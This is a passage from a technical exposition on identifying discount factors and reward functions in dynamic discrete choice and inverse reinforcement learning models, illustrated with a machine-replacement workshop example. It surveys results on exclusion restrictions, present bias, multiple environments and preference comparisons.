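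Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, later showed that the number of solutions is at most the number of states, $|S|$. Each entry of $(I-\beta P_0)^{-1}$ is a polynomial in $\beta$ divided by the determinant of $I-\beta P_0$, so multiplying through by this determinant turns the equation into a polynomial equation in $\beta$ of degree at most $|S|$.

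More than one discount factor can fit the same choices because $\beta$ has two effects. It determines how much the agent cares about the next period, and it also changes how much the next period's values differ between states. An impatient agent facing a large difference in those values may respond exactly as much as a patient agent facing a small one.

Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions. The agent takes the non-reference action in 50% of visits to the first state and 49% of visits to the second, so $L=0.04$. If the action's reward is the same in those two states, $\beta$ may be either 0.34 or 0.95. The relevant difference in future values is about 0.12 if $\beta$ is 0.34 and about 0.04 if it is 0.95, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives about 0.04 both times. The action's reward in each of the two states is about 0.08 with the lower $\beta$ and about 0.28 with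 the higher one. Assuming equal current values instead of equal rewards gives a single answer, $\beta=0.31$.

A second restriction often leaves only one possible $\beta$. In another of their examples, one restriction allows 0.17 or 0.90, a second allows 0.07 or 0.90, and only 0.90 satisfies both. This works much less well with a finite record of choices. When they added noise too small to change the second decimal place of any choice probability, the solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. Once they allowed for the noise, every $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91 remained possible. They recommend reporting a set like this rather than a single number.

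### Why renewal and stopping problems have one answer

In the workshop, replacing a machine always leads to a good one, so every row of $P_0$ is the same. The entries of $D$ sum to zero, because $D$ adds two probability distributions and subtracts two others. Multiplying $D$ by a matrix with identical rows therefore gives zero, so the terms in $\beta^2$ and higher powers vanish. The remaining equation is linear in $\beta$ and has one solution if $Dm$ isn't zero.

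Here the current value of keeping a machine is its reward, so the two kinds of restriction are the same. For the workshop, $Dm$ is $\tfrac12\log2.5=0.458$. If the two rewards differ by a known amount, the observer subtracts that amount from $L$ before dividing by $Dm$. With a difference of 0.974, the discount factor is $(1.386-0.974)/0.458$, which is 0.9 again.

The same holds for Zurcher's buses, because a new engine starts at zero miles whatever the old one's mileage. But the observer would need two mileages at which running a bus costs the same, and Abbring and Daljord admit that this is questionable for engines that wear out gradually. The higher terms also vanish in stopping problems, such as a firm's decision to leave its market for good, because the value of leaving is the same in every state.

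The equation may have more solutions if the effect of today's choice lasts longer. Suppose the agent takes either $a$ or the reference action today, and then the reference action for $\rho$ periods. If the state after that has the same distribution in both cases, the equation is a polynomial of degree $\rho$ and has at most $\rho$ solutions.

The choices of a firm that can leave and come back are also consistent with only one $\beta$ if leaving is free, entering is costly and the observer has a suitable pair of profit states. If entering is also free, the firm can maximise each period's profit separately, so its entries and exits carry no information about its patience.

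If the effects of a choice wear off quickly, the equation has only one solution for $\beta$, but it can also have only one when the effects last. In a stylised model of women's work, experience grows on the job and decays outside it, and its effects never disappear completely. The right-hand side of the equation still rises steadily with $\beta$, so it equals $L$ only at the true value of 0.80. Using Magnac and Thesmar's linear equation in this model would give a discount factor of about 2.

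### How a restriction makes the model testable

Without restrictions, the model fits any choice probabilities at any $\beta$, so choice data cannot refute it. A restriction can make the model refutable, because the resulting equation for $\beta$ may have no solution between 0 and 1.

Suppose the observer assumes that keeping a machine earns the same whether it is good or worn. In the workshop, $\beta$ would then have to be $1.386/0.458=3.03$. This is above 1, so she must reject the assumption or some other part of the model. If good and worn machines earn the same when kept and the same when replaced, their condition doesn't matter, and the operator should replace both equally often. But in the log, the operator replaces good machines 20% of the time and worn ones 50% of the time.

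Choice data can sometimes give a reason to prefer one restriction over another. In the three-state example with solutions at 0.34 and 0.95, Abbring and Daljord lower one choice probability from 49% to 48%. The restriction on rewards then has no solution, but the restriction on current values still has one, at 0.72.

A false restriction may also pass the test. The observer who assumed a difference in rewards of 1.2 found an acceptable $\beta$ of 0.41, with rewards that fit the log exactly. In the workshop, any assumed difference above 0.928 and up to 1.386 passes, so she needs an independent reason to believe hers.

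### Final periods

A known end date can also help identify the discount factor. Suppose the workshop will close after one last period and the observer knows that replacing always earns 0. In the last period the operator has no future to consider, so the observer can infer the rewards directly from the choices. With the original rewards, the operator replaces only 14% of good machines and 30% of worn ones, and the log odds of keeping a worn machine are 0.825, which equals the reward for keeping it.

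One period earlier, the operator replaces 19% of good machines and 47% of worn ones. The log odds of keeping a worn machine are 0.137, down from 0.825 in the last period, because a good machine will be worth 0.764 more than a worn one in the last period. The discount factor $\beta$ therefore satisfies $0.137=0.825-0.764\beta$, which gives $\beta=0.9$.

Magnac and Thesmar show that an end date alone doesn't identify $\beta$. The observer must also assume that rewards are the same in the last two periods, which is an exclusion restriction with time as the state. An operator who neglects a workshop that is about to close would violate this assumption. Abbring and Daljord prove that when the restriction compares earlier periods, the number of solutions for $\beta$ can be as large as the number of periods from the earlier of the two to the end.

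### Rewards with few parameters

Most applied studies instead restrict the reward to a formula. *Joint Analysis of the Discount Factor and Payoff Parameters* (Komarova, Sanches and colleagues, 2018) studies rewards that are a weighted sum of known functions, with unknown weights. For a fixed $\beta$, the differences in $Q$ are linear in the weights, so least squares finds the best weights directly. The observer can then plot the misfit of the best weights for each $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If the misfit is zero at only one value, that value is the true discount factor. A further condition ensures that only one set of weights fits there.

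Choices can narrow down $\beta$ only if the formula for the reward is restrictive enough. A formula with a separate weight for each state-action pair can represent any reward, so every $\beta$ fits the choices again.

In the workshop, suppose the observer knows that replacing earns 0 and that running a worn machine earns a fixed share of what running a good one earns. The share she assumes affects her estimate of $\beta$, and so how patient the operator appears. The true share, 46%, gives a $\beta$ of 0.9. Assuming 40% would give 0.76, while assuming 50% would give 1.01 and force her to reject the model.

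Abbring and Daljord similarly worry that when a study combines an exclusion restriction with a formula, it's unclear how much of the estimate comes from the economic argument and how much from the formula, which is usually more arbitrary. They suggest estimating $\beta$ from the exclusion restriction first and the rewards afterwards.

Sometimes the setting justifies the reward formula. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) estimates the discount factors of bidders whose payoff from winning is an unknown value minus an observed price. Because the price enters with a known weight, the reward can't be adjusted freely to make up for a different $\beta$.

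Komarova and colleagues also show how to recover some parts of the reward without knowing $\beta$. When conditions are otherwise the same, a firm already in a market and a firm outside it face the same future if both choose to be active or both choose to stay out. The difference between their log odds of being active therefore depends only on today's switching costs. It identifies the sunk cost of entry, the part of the entry cost that a firm can't recover by leaving, but not the entry cost and the scrap value separately.

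Economic theory may also suggest a shape for the reward without giving a formula. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that assumptions such as monotonicity and concavity restrict $\beta$ through polynomial equations and inequalities. In our workshop, assuming that a good machine earns more than a worn one doesn't narrow $\beta$, because the table's formulas satisfy this inequality at every $\beta$. But if we knew that running a worn machine earns at least 0.5 more than replacing it, we could rule out every $\beta$ below 0.55.

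### Several experts with different horizons

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. They note that more reward functions fit the experts' behavior when the discount factors are unknown. They develop two algorithms that find a shared reward function and a discount factor for each expert to reproduce the experts' policies.

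A second operator's choices do provide some information about the discount factor. Suppose this operator has a $\beta$ of 0.5 and the same rewards as the first, and so replaces 17% of good machines and 40% of worn ones. The observer knows that replacing earns 0 and that the operators share their rewards, but she doesn't know the other rewards or either discount factor. She now has four choice probabilities for four unknowns, which may be enough to recover them.

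It isn't, because both states give her the same equation for the discount factors:

$$0.916\,\beta_1-0.861\,\beta_2=0.394.$$

The true discount factors, 0.9 for the first operator and 0.5 for the second, satisfy it. So do 0.43 and 0, with rewards of 1.58 for keeping a good machine and 0.39 for keeping a worn one. She can conclude that the first operator is more patient, with a $\beta$ of at least 0.43, and that the second operator's $\beta$ is below 0.61. Without the second operator, she couldn't have ruled out any value of $\beta$.

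### When the agent may lose an option

The agent's response to losing a future option can reveal $\beta$ too. Schneider (2020), in *Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, imagines that Zurcher has one spare engine in stock and must order another after using it. A strike could delay the delivery and leave him unable to replace an engine in the next period. The strike doesn't affect today's rewards or how engines wear, so he would respond to it only if he cares about the future.

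In the workshop, an operator who replaces a machine today will have a good one next period. If the operator would otherwise keep 80% of good machines, being unable to replace that one lowers the operator's expected payoff by $-\log0.8=0.223$. A strike that prevents its replacement with probability 1/2 therefore lowers the log odds of replacing today by $0.112\,\beta$. If the observer sees the log odds fall by 0.100, she can conclude that $\beta$ is 0.9.

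The equation is always linear, so it gives a single discount factor whenever the expected loss isn't zero. The observer doesn't need an anchor action, because the rewards cancel when periods with and without a strike are compared. The difficulty is finding an event that changes only the agent's future options. A strike that also raised the price of engines wouldn't work.

### Present bias and the dispute over Fang and Wang

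So far we have assumed that each further period of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same factor. People often don't discount like this. In Richard Thaler's example, many would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in a year and a day than one in a year. Economists model this with a second number, $\kappa$, where $0<\kappa\le 1$, which multiplies every reward that isn't immediate. The weights on successive periods are then 1, $\kappa\beta$, $\kappa\beta^2$ and so on. Setting $\kappa=1$ gives ordinary discounting.

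An agent with $\kappa$ below 1 disagrees with its own future choices. A sophisticated agent foresees this, a naive one expects not to be biased later, and a partially naive one underestimates its future bias.

Hanming Fang and Yang Wang published a model of partially naive agents in 2015 and used it to study women's decisions about mammograms. Their Proposition 2 claimed that exclusion restrictions identify the model "generically", which normally means everywhere except in negligible special cases. In *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) call the proposition "void". Fang and Wang's definition of "generic" is so weak that a model can satisfy it without being identified anywhere, and Abbring and Daljord give an example. They also argue that the proof is incorrect and incomplete.

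This left open whether present bias can be identified at all. Abbring, Daljord and Fedor Iskhakov took up the question in the paper that also limits the number of ordinary discount factors. A draft appeared online in 2019, and Abbring and Iskhakov released the 2020 version in 2025, without its empirical results. The paper covers sophisticated agents, and identification requires at least two exclusion restrictions because there are now two unknowns.

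In their three-period example, the agent in the second period gives the third a weight of $\kappa\beta$, so second-period choices can reveal only that product. In the first period, the agent gives the third a weight of $\kappa\beta^2$ and also anticipates how its later self will choose. Once the product is known, first-period choices can therefore separate $\kappa$ from $\beta$. With an infinite horizon, two restrictions leave at most $|S|^2$ possible pairs $(\kappa, \beta)$, unless their equations share a common factor.

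Abbring and colleagues think their results confirm that a related model of welfare benefits is identified, and possibly Fang and Wang's model too. So the objection to Fang and Wang's proof doesn't necessarily extend to its conclusion. But formal identification doesn't guarantee useful estimates. In Abbring and colleagues' simulations, the product $\kappa\beta$ can be estimated precisely but $\kappa$ and $\beta$ can't be separately, because they are almost interchangeable in the equations.

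In the workshop they are completely interchangeable. Suppose the observer knows all four rewards. The formulas for the two rewards of keeping a machine become

$$r(\text{good},\text{keep})=\log4+\tfrac12\kappa\beta G,\qquad r(\text{worn},\text{keep})=\kappa\beta G,\qquad G=\frac{\log2.5}{1-0.1\,\beta(1-\kappa)}.$$

Both equations depend on the same quantity, $\kappa\beta G$, so the second adds no information to the first. With the same rewards, a sophisticated operator with $\beta=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.90$ can make exactly the same choices as our operator with $\beta=0.9$ and no present bias.

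Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals more directly. Someone who pays to restrict their own future choices, for example by locking up savings, gives much clearer evidence of present bias than someone who only responds to future prices.

In machine learning, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, IRL generally can't infer enough about its reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

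### What applied studies do

Most applied studies don't estimate $\beta$. Hao and colleagues report that these studies usually fix its annual value between 0.9 and 0.99, and 0.95 is a common choice. The value depends on the length of a period, so 0.95 a year is equivalent to about 0.996 a month.

Some studies check whether their choice of discount factor affects their conclusions. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) uses 0.95, repeats its main analysis at 0.90 and 0.99, and finds that its conclusions hold at all three values. This check is sensible, but the range is narrow. In our example, raising $\beta$ from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the reward for keeping a worn machine from 0.825 to 0.907, whereas lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces the reward to 0.458.

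Lower values are plausible. According to Hao and colleagues, several of the studies that do estimate $\beta$ find it below 0.9. One study of margarine purchases estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41, assuming that the prices of rival brands don't affect the reward from buying a given brand. At that rate, shoppers would value a dollar's worth of benefit four weeks away at less than three cents. It seems more likely that they don't plan their margarine purchases, or that the assumption is wrong.

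## Assumptions and new environments that narrow the rewards

We again take the discount factor as known, along with the operator's beliefs and the distribution of the shocks. The observer still can't tell apart rewards that differ by a potential. In the workshop, this leaves two numbers undetermined, one of which only sets the zero point of reward. An anchor action fixes both by assumption. The observer can instead assume something about the form of the reward, or watch the operator under different conditions.

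### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward is $R(s)$ whatever the operator does, it cancels when we compare two actions in the same state. With $\sigma=1$, the log odds then depend only on the future:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)}=\beta\Big(E[V(s')|s,a]-E[V(s')|s,a']\Big).$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a state-only reward fits the choices if and only if some $V$ solves these equations for every state and pair of actions. They also show that this reward is unique up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected value next period is the same for every action. We can add any such function to $V$ because it drops out of the right-hand side.

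The workshop meets this condition. An operator who earns 1 in every period that begins with a good machine and 0 otherwise replaces 63% of good machines and 74% of worn ones, so the log odds of replacing are 0.524 and 1.048. The second figure is twice the first because replacing a good machine avoids a 50% risk of having a worn one next period, while replacing a worn machine avoids a 100% risk. Dividing 1.048 by the discount factor, 0.9, gives 1.164 as the extra value of a good machine over a worn one, and the Bellman equation then gives $R(\text{good})-R(\text{worn})=1$.

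The condition fails if part of the state moves in a fixed rotation. Suppose the workshop alternates between day and night shifts. If we add 1 to every daytime reward and subtract $1/0.9$ from every night-time reward, each night's loss cancels the previous day's gain after discounting, so the operator's choices stay the same. The original and changed rewards both depend only on the state, but they don't differ by a constant.

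When transitions are deterministic, Cao and colleagues give a simple test. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. The choices identify the reward exactly when these links connect all the states. No link joins a day state to a night state, because day always leads to night and night to day, so the choices don't identify the reward.

Our original operator's reward depends on the action, and the observer can tell from the log that a state-only reward is the wrong assumption. The log odds of replacing are −1.386 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one, and no $V$ produces both. If she ignored this and fitted $V$ by least squares, she would conclude that a worn machine is worth 0.62 more than a good one, when it is actually worth 0.92 less. In other cases she cannot detect a false assumption. If we alter the reward of the operator who earns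 1 for a good machine by any potential, the choices stay the same, and a state-only reward still fits them perfectly.

### Formulas with a few parameters

Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=\sum_k w_kf_k(s,a)$, with unknown weights $w_k$. Two sets of weights imply the same choices exactly when the difference between their rewards comes from a potential, meaning it has the form $h(s)-\beta E[h(s')|s,a]$ for some function $h$. The choices therefore identify the weights if no weighted sum of the features with at least one nonzero weight has this form.

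A plausible formula may satisfy this condition and still be wrong. Suppose the observer assumes that a machine's output depends on its condition, that replacing it has a fixed cost, and that the new machine arrives after closing time, so replacement doesn't interrupt production. She would infer from the log that a good machine produces 2.16 more per period than a worn one and is worth 3.08 more, and that a replacement costs 2.77. In fact replacement does interrupt production, and a good machine produces only 0.97 more per period and is worth only 0.92 more.

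If her formula were wrong, she couldn't tell from the log, because the formula has two free parameters apart from the zero point and has to match only two choice probabilities. With more states than parameters, she would have a chance of rejecting it.

More data would only make her more certain of the wrong numbers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study linear formulas estimated from $n$ histories and prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Their result holds even if no weights reproduce the agent's behaviour, in which case the estimates approach the weights that come closest. They measure the error by its effect on how well the model fits, so the measured error can be small even when the estimate of a weight that is hard to infer from the choices is far off.

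### Rewards that stay the same, or seldom change

If the workshop has a known closing date, the observer can assume that the reward is the same in every period until then. Cao and colleagues prove that this assumption can let her identify the reward up to a constant if she knows what the agent receives at the end. The agent must also be able to reach every state by the same date, and different sequences of actions must divide its time between the states in enough different ways.

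In the workshop, the last two periods are enough. Earlier, the observer assumed that replacing earns 0 and found the discount factor from the fall in the log odds of keeping a worn machine. If she knows the discount factor instead, she can infer from the same fall that a good machine is worth 0.764 more than a worn one in the last period. The differences in reward between keeping and replacing, 1.799 for a good machine and 0.825 for a worn one, already produce this whole gap, since $\log(1+e^{1.799})-\log(1+e^{0.825})=0.764$. So replacing must earn the same in both states, which she had to assume when she used replacing as an anchor.

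Someone's reward may change over time, as when an animal gets thirsty. If it can change in any way, then any value function fits the choices, and the observer can't narrow down the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* allows changes but looks for the reward with the fewest changes. The algorithm starts from the last period and works backwards, extending each stretch of constant reward for as long as some constant reward can explain the choices. This greedy method provably finds the smallest possible number of changes.

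In a test on a grid of 25 squares, the true reward changed five times in 50 periods. With 200,000 recorded histories the method found 1.1 changes on average, and with a million it found 3.5. It needed eight million to find all five every time, which is more data than most real observers will have about such a small environment.

A second method in the same paper assumes that the rewards of all periods are mixtures of a few unknown features. A matrix with each period's reward as a column therefore has low rank. Minimising rank is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, which computers can do efficiently. In the test, an agent's interest in reaching home and water drifted over time, and the method recovered both features.

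Both methods accept only rewards that fit the choices and pick the simplest of them, so a false assumption is hard to detect. For example, an operator whose reward changes every period through a changing potential behaves exactly like one whose reward never changes, so the first method would detect no changes.

### A second environment

We can assume less about the reward if we observe the operator under other conditions. Suppose the operator also runs a second workshop with the same rewards, but where every good machine that is kept wears out within one period.

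Write $P_1h$ and $P_2h$ for the expected value of $h$ next period in each workshop, as a function of the state and action. The first log rules out every reward except those of the form $r+h_1-\beta P_1h_1$, and the second rules out every reward except those of the form $r+h_2-\beta P_2h_2$. A reward survives both only if it has both forms, which requires

$$h_1-\beta P_1h_1=h_2-\beta P_2h_2\qquad\text{in every state and for every action.}$$

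Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if this equation holds only when at least one of the potentials is constant. The observer then either recovers the reward up to a constant or finds that no single reward fits both logs. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of potentials, as we do here. Cao and colleagues derive their result for agents with an entropy bonus, but it also holds for agents with shocks, by the theorem in Kang's lecture note.

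For the two workshops, the four equations are:

- Replacing a good machine: $0.1h_1(\text{good})=0.1h_2(\text{good})$, so the potentials agree for good machines.
- Keeping a worn machine: $0.1h_1(\text{worn})=0.1h_2(\text{worn})$, so they agree for worn machines too.
- Replacing a worn machine: $h_1(\text{worn})-0.9h_1(\text{good})=h_2(\text{worn})-0.9h_2(\text{good})$, which adds nothing new.
- Keeping a good machine: $0.55h_1(\text{good})-0.45h_1(\text{worn})=h_2(\text{good})-0.9h_2(\text{worn})$. Since the potentials agree, this simplifies to $h_1(\text{good})=h_1(\text{worn})$.

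Both potentials must therefore equal the same constant, and only the zero point of the reward remains unknown.

The observer can now compute the rewards. In the second workshop the operator replaces 23% of good machines and 44% of worn ones, so the log odds of keeping are 1.211 and 0.237. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the extra value of a good machine over a worn one in each workshop. Since the rewards are the same, they cancel when we subtract the second workshop's log odds from the first's:

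$$1.386-1.211=0.9D_2-0.45D_1,\qquad 0-0.237=0.9D_2-0.9D_1.$$

The solution is $D_1=0.916$ and $D_2=0.653$. The rewards calculated from these values confirm that replacing earns the same in both states. If the supplier had paid a trade-in allowance for good machines, the observer would have discovered it from these rewards.

The second workshop also reveals the mistake about closing time, because an observer using the wrong formula would expect the operator to replace 30% of both good and worn machines there. In general, two environments provide $|S||A|$ equations for $2|S|$ unknown values, so there are often extra equations for checking whether the two agents share a reward.

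### Environments that add little or nothing

A second environment can have different transition probabilities and still add no information about the reward. For example, the two transition laws described earlier as equivalent beliefs could describe two real workshops, one dry and one damp. A worn machine is 30 percentage points more likely in the damp workshop whatever the operator does, so the operator makes the same choices in both. For every potential in one workshop, some potential in the other changes the reward in the same way, so observing both workshops narrows the reward no further than observing one.

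Most pairs of environments lie between these extremes. If replacements are always good in both workshops, any difference in how fast kept machines wear satisfies the condition for recovery, but a small difference makes the estimate very sensitive to error. With wear rates of 50% and 51%, the observer has to divide by a difference of $0.9\times0.01$, so an error of 0.01 in the log odds for good machines would move her estimate of $D_1$ by 1.1, more than its true value. With wear rates of 50% and 100%, the same error moves it by only 0.02. She would need about 62,500 visits to the good state to estimate these log odds with a standard error of 0.01.

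Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into one that a computer can check. Write $P_{i,a}$ for the transition matrix of action $a$ in environment $i$, and stack the equations for all the actions:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix} I-\beta_1P_{1,a_1} & I-\beta_2P_{2,a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\beta_1P_{1,a_{|A|}} & I-\beta_2P_{2,a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

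The two logs identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of $M$ is $2|S|-1$. In the workshops with wear rates of 50% and 100%, the rank is 3, as required.

If the observer has estimated the transition matrices, small errors can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a margin of safety based on the second-smallest singular value of $M$. If the wear rate of good machines is the only uncertain number, the check is conclusive when her estimates are within about 5 percentage points for rates of 50% and 100%, or within about 0.2 points for rates of 50% and 51%.

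Changing the discount factor, like changing the transitions, can narrow the rewards. If two agents share a reward and a transition law but have different, known discount factors, the observer can recover the reward under the same condition on transitions that Cao and colleagues found for state-only rewards. The workshop meets this condition. Earlier, observing a second operator with a discount factor of 0.5 wasn't enough to recover either operator's discount factor. If the observer already knows both discount factors, observing that operator is enough to recover the rewards without an anchor.

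All these results assume that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. This loses no generality in one environment, because only the average reward of an action matters there. With two environments the assumption matters a lot, because the average can change with the transitions. The 1.799 for keeping a good machine could be an average of 3.597 if the machine survives and 0 if it wears out, or the other way round. In the second workshop, where it always wears out, keeping it would then earn 0 or 3.597. The observer could no longer equate the rewards for keeping a good machine in the two workshops, which was the equation that made the potentials constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that if rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits the old environment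 can have any average value in the new one for the state–action pairs whose transitions have changed.

### What no number of experts can reveal

The matrix grows with the number of experts, and for $k$ experts the required rank is $k|S|-1$. Rolland and colleagues show that this rank cannot be reached in one common case. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. Adding a bonus for sunny days changes no choice in any environment, because no action affects the weather. The observer therefore can't detect the bonus however many experts she watches, even if the weather differs between environments.

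The observer may not need to recover the exact reward. An agent that can't influence the weather will also ignore the bonus in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two experts gives the right policy in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow the rewards further. For example, every reward that fits the operator in the dry workshop also predicts the operator's choices in the damp one, though the observer can't recover the reward from either workshop or from both together.

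An experiment tested this on a grid with 100 squares and a wind that pushes the agent around. Observing more experts, each with a different distribution of winds, narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four experts, and adding more made no difference. The reward was still not identified, but the recovered reward produced the right policy under winds that none of the experts had faced.

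Their other test uses a standard economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. With two levels of volatility the rank was 552, far short of the required 799, yet the rewards that fitted still predicted the firm's behaviour at a much higher volatility. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, it became fully identified, including its zero point. The zero point is identified because no combination of these features is constant. If the firm also cared about its reputation, for example, the weights would be wrong.

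### An experimenter who chooses the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer design the environments, which she has so far had to take as given. She may impose any transition law. Their agent has no shocks, and its reward depends only on the state.

To find the best state first, she puts the states in pairs and gives the agent two actions, one to stay and one to move to the other state in the pair. The agent will settle in whichever state it prefers. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates, so repeating it soon leaves only one. She finds the worst state in the same way.

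Next, she makes the best and worst states permanent and offers the agent a choice in every other state. It can stay where it is forever, or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the agent accepts, she makes the gamble less attractive, and if it refuses, more so. At the $\alpha$ that makes the agent indifferent,

$$R(s)=\alpha R_{\min}+(1-\alpha)R_{\max}.$$

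Each experiment uses transitions to construct von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, and halves the range of possible values of $\alpha$ for all states at once. With 1,000 states and a target precision of 0.001, about 30 experiments are enough. The method measures reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. Without shocks to set the unit of reward, nothing more can be learned.

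Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control over a real agent's environment. If the experimenter has only a limited set of environments, they suggest always choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining rewards. This rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. They tried it with mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, where the experimenter can build walls but can't transport the agent across the maze. Rewards ranged from 0 to 10, and with a single maze even the best method they tried left an error of more than 5.

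The follow-up by Amin, Jiang and Singh, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), aims at rewards that generalise to new tasks.

### Rust's proposition on arbitrary experiments

In his 2003 slides, Rust makes a much broader claim. If the econometrician can run any experiment on her subjects and change their beliefs as she pleases, their choices identify the whole structure: the reward, the beliefs, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. Rust gives no proof, but we can see in the workshop how part of a proof might go.

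Suppose the observer can promise to install a good machine on a certain night, whatever the operator does before then. The promise works like a closing date. If the installation is tonight, the log odds of keeping a worn machine are again 0.825, the difference in reward. If it is tomorrow night, they are again 0.137, and if it is the night after, 0.014. Delaying the installation from tomorrow night to the night after therefore lowers the log odds by 0.123. The observer can also calculate from the choices that this delay raises the advantage of having a good machine tomorrow by 0.137. She can then find the discount factor without an anchor, as $0.123/0.137=0.9$.

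Once she knew the reward and the discount factor, she could infer the operator's original beliefs, for instance by using Batra's bets on the next state.

This only works if the operator believes the promises. An operator who thinks tonight's promise has an 80% chance of being kept would have log odds of 0.66 instead of 0.825, and the observer would report the wrong reward. The observer could correct for this doubt if she could measure it, but if she could measure beliefs, she wouldn't need to infer them from choices. The experiments also must not change the rewards or the shocks, as they would if the operator resented being experimented on or enjoyed the attention.

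The distribution of the shocks is harder still to recover. To learn how likely a very large shock is, the observer has to make one action far better than another and see how often the operator still takes the worse one. By changing transitions, she can at most make one action lead to the best state forever and the other to the worst state forever. The difference in value between these is finite, so she learns nothing about shocks too large for that difference to affect the choice. To learn about those, she would have to add rewards whose value to the operator she knows. So "arbitrary experiments" must include control over rewards as well as over transitions and beliefs. Even then, the unit and zero point of reward remain conventions.

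### Judgements about histories instead of choices

The observer can also ask someone to compare histories. Companies that train AI systems often do this by having a person watch two clips of behaviour and say which is better. Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data, for several kinds of data. In their main model of comparisons, the judge prefers a history with total discounted reward $G_1$ to one with $G_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)})$, so the judge often makes mistakes when the two totals are close.

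| Record, in one fixed environment | Changes to the reward that it can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | none |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | potentials that are equal in all possible starting states |
| Comparisons of lotteries over complete histories | the same potentials, and any change of unit |
| Choice probabilities | all potentials |
| All the optimal actions in each state | any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

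The table leaves out rewards for events that can't happen, and it assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

Clips reveal more about the reward than complete histories do because a potential's contribution to a clip depends on where the clip ends. Over a complete history, a potential $h$ adds only $h(s_0)$, but over a clip of $n$ periods it adds $h(s_0)-\beta^nh(s_n)$ on average. For example, a judge might compare a one-period clip of an operator keeping a worn machine with one of an operator replacing it. Under the original reward, the clips earn 0.825 and 0, and the judge prefers keeping 70% of the time. Altering the reward by a potential of 1 for worn machines leaves the operator's choices unchanged, but the clips then earn 0.925 and 1, and the judge prefers keeping only 48% of the time.

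Noise is useful here, as it was in the operator's choices. We can infer how much better one history is than another from how often a noisy judge ranks them wrongly, whereas we learn only which is better from a judge who never makes a mistake. Skalse and colleagues find that a perfect ranking of histories isn't enough to compute the best policy when transitions are random, because we can't infer from it how the judge would compare a gamble with a certainty. They also warn that the advantage of noise depends on its exact form and on having each pair judged many times.

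Some of these records complement each other. Comparisons of lotteries rule out most potentials but leave the unit of reward open, while choice probabilities fix the unit but rule out no potentials. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two complementary records always leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. If the workshop can start with either kind of machine, lottery comparisons and choice probabilities together identify the reward up to a constant.

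The result for clips assumes that the judge adds up only the rewards within each clip. A judge who knows the trade will notice that one clip ends with a good machine and the other with a worn one, and may give credit for that. If she counts the full value of the machine left at the end, she is comparing the two $Q$s, which are equal for a worn machine. She will then prefer each clip half the time, whichever of the two rewards is true.

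## Which predictions survive the ambiguity

An observer who can't recover the operator's reward may still predict what the operator would do under new conditions, which economists call a counterfactual. A counterfactual is identified if every set of primitives that fits the log gives the same answer. We again assume that the observer knows the discount factor, the operator's beliefs and the distribution of the shocks, so only the potential is unknown.

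### A payment for replacing

Suppose the government starts paying the operator 0.5 for every replacement. In general, let $c(s,a)$ be any payment whose size the observer knows. It makes no difference whether we add the payment or the potential first:

$$r_h(s,a)+c(s,a)=(r+c)(s,a)+h(s)-\beta E[h(s')|s,a].$$

The right-hand side is the true reward with the payment included, altered by a potential. Adding a potential never changes behaviour, so every reward that fits the old log gives the same prediction of behaviour under the payment. In the workshop, the operator would replace 27.7% of good machines and 58.7% of worn ones, up from 20% and 50%.

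The observer can also tell how much the payment is worth to the operator. A potential raises the value of each state by $h(s)$ before and after the change, so it cancels when we subtract one value from the other. The payment is worth 1.75 to an operator with a good machine and 1.91 to one with a worn machine.

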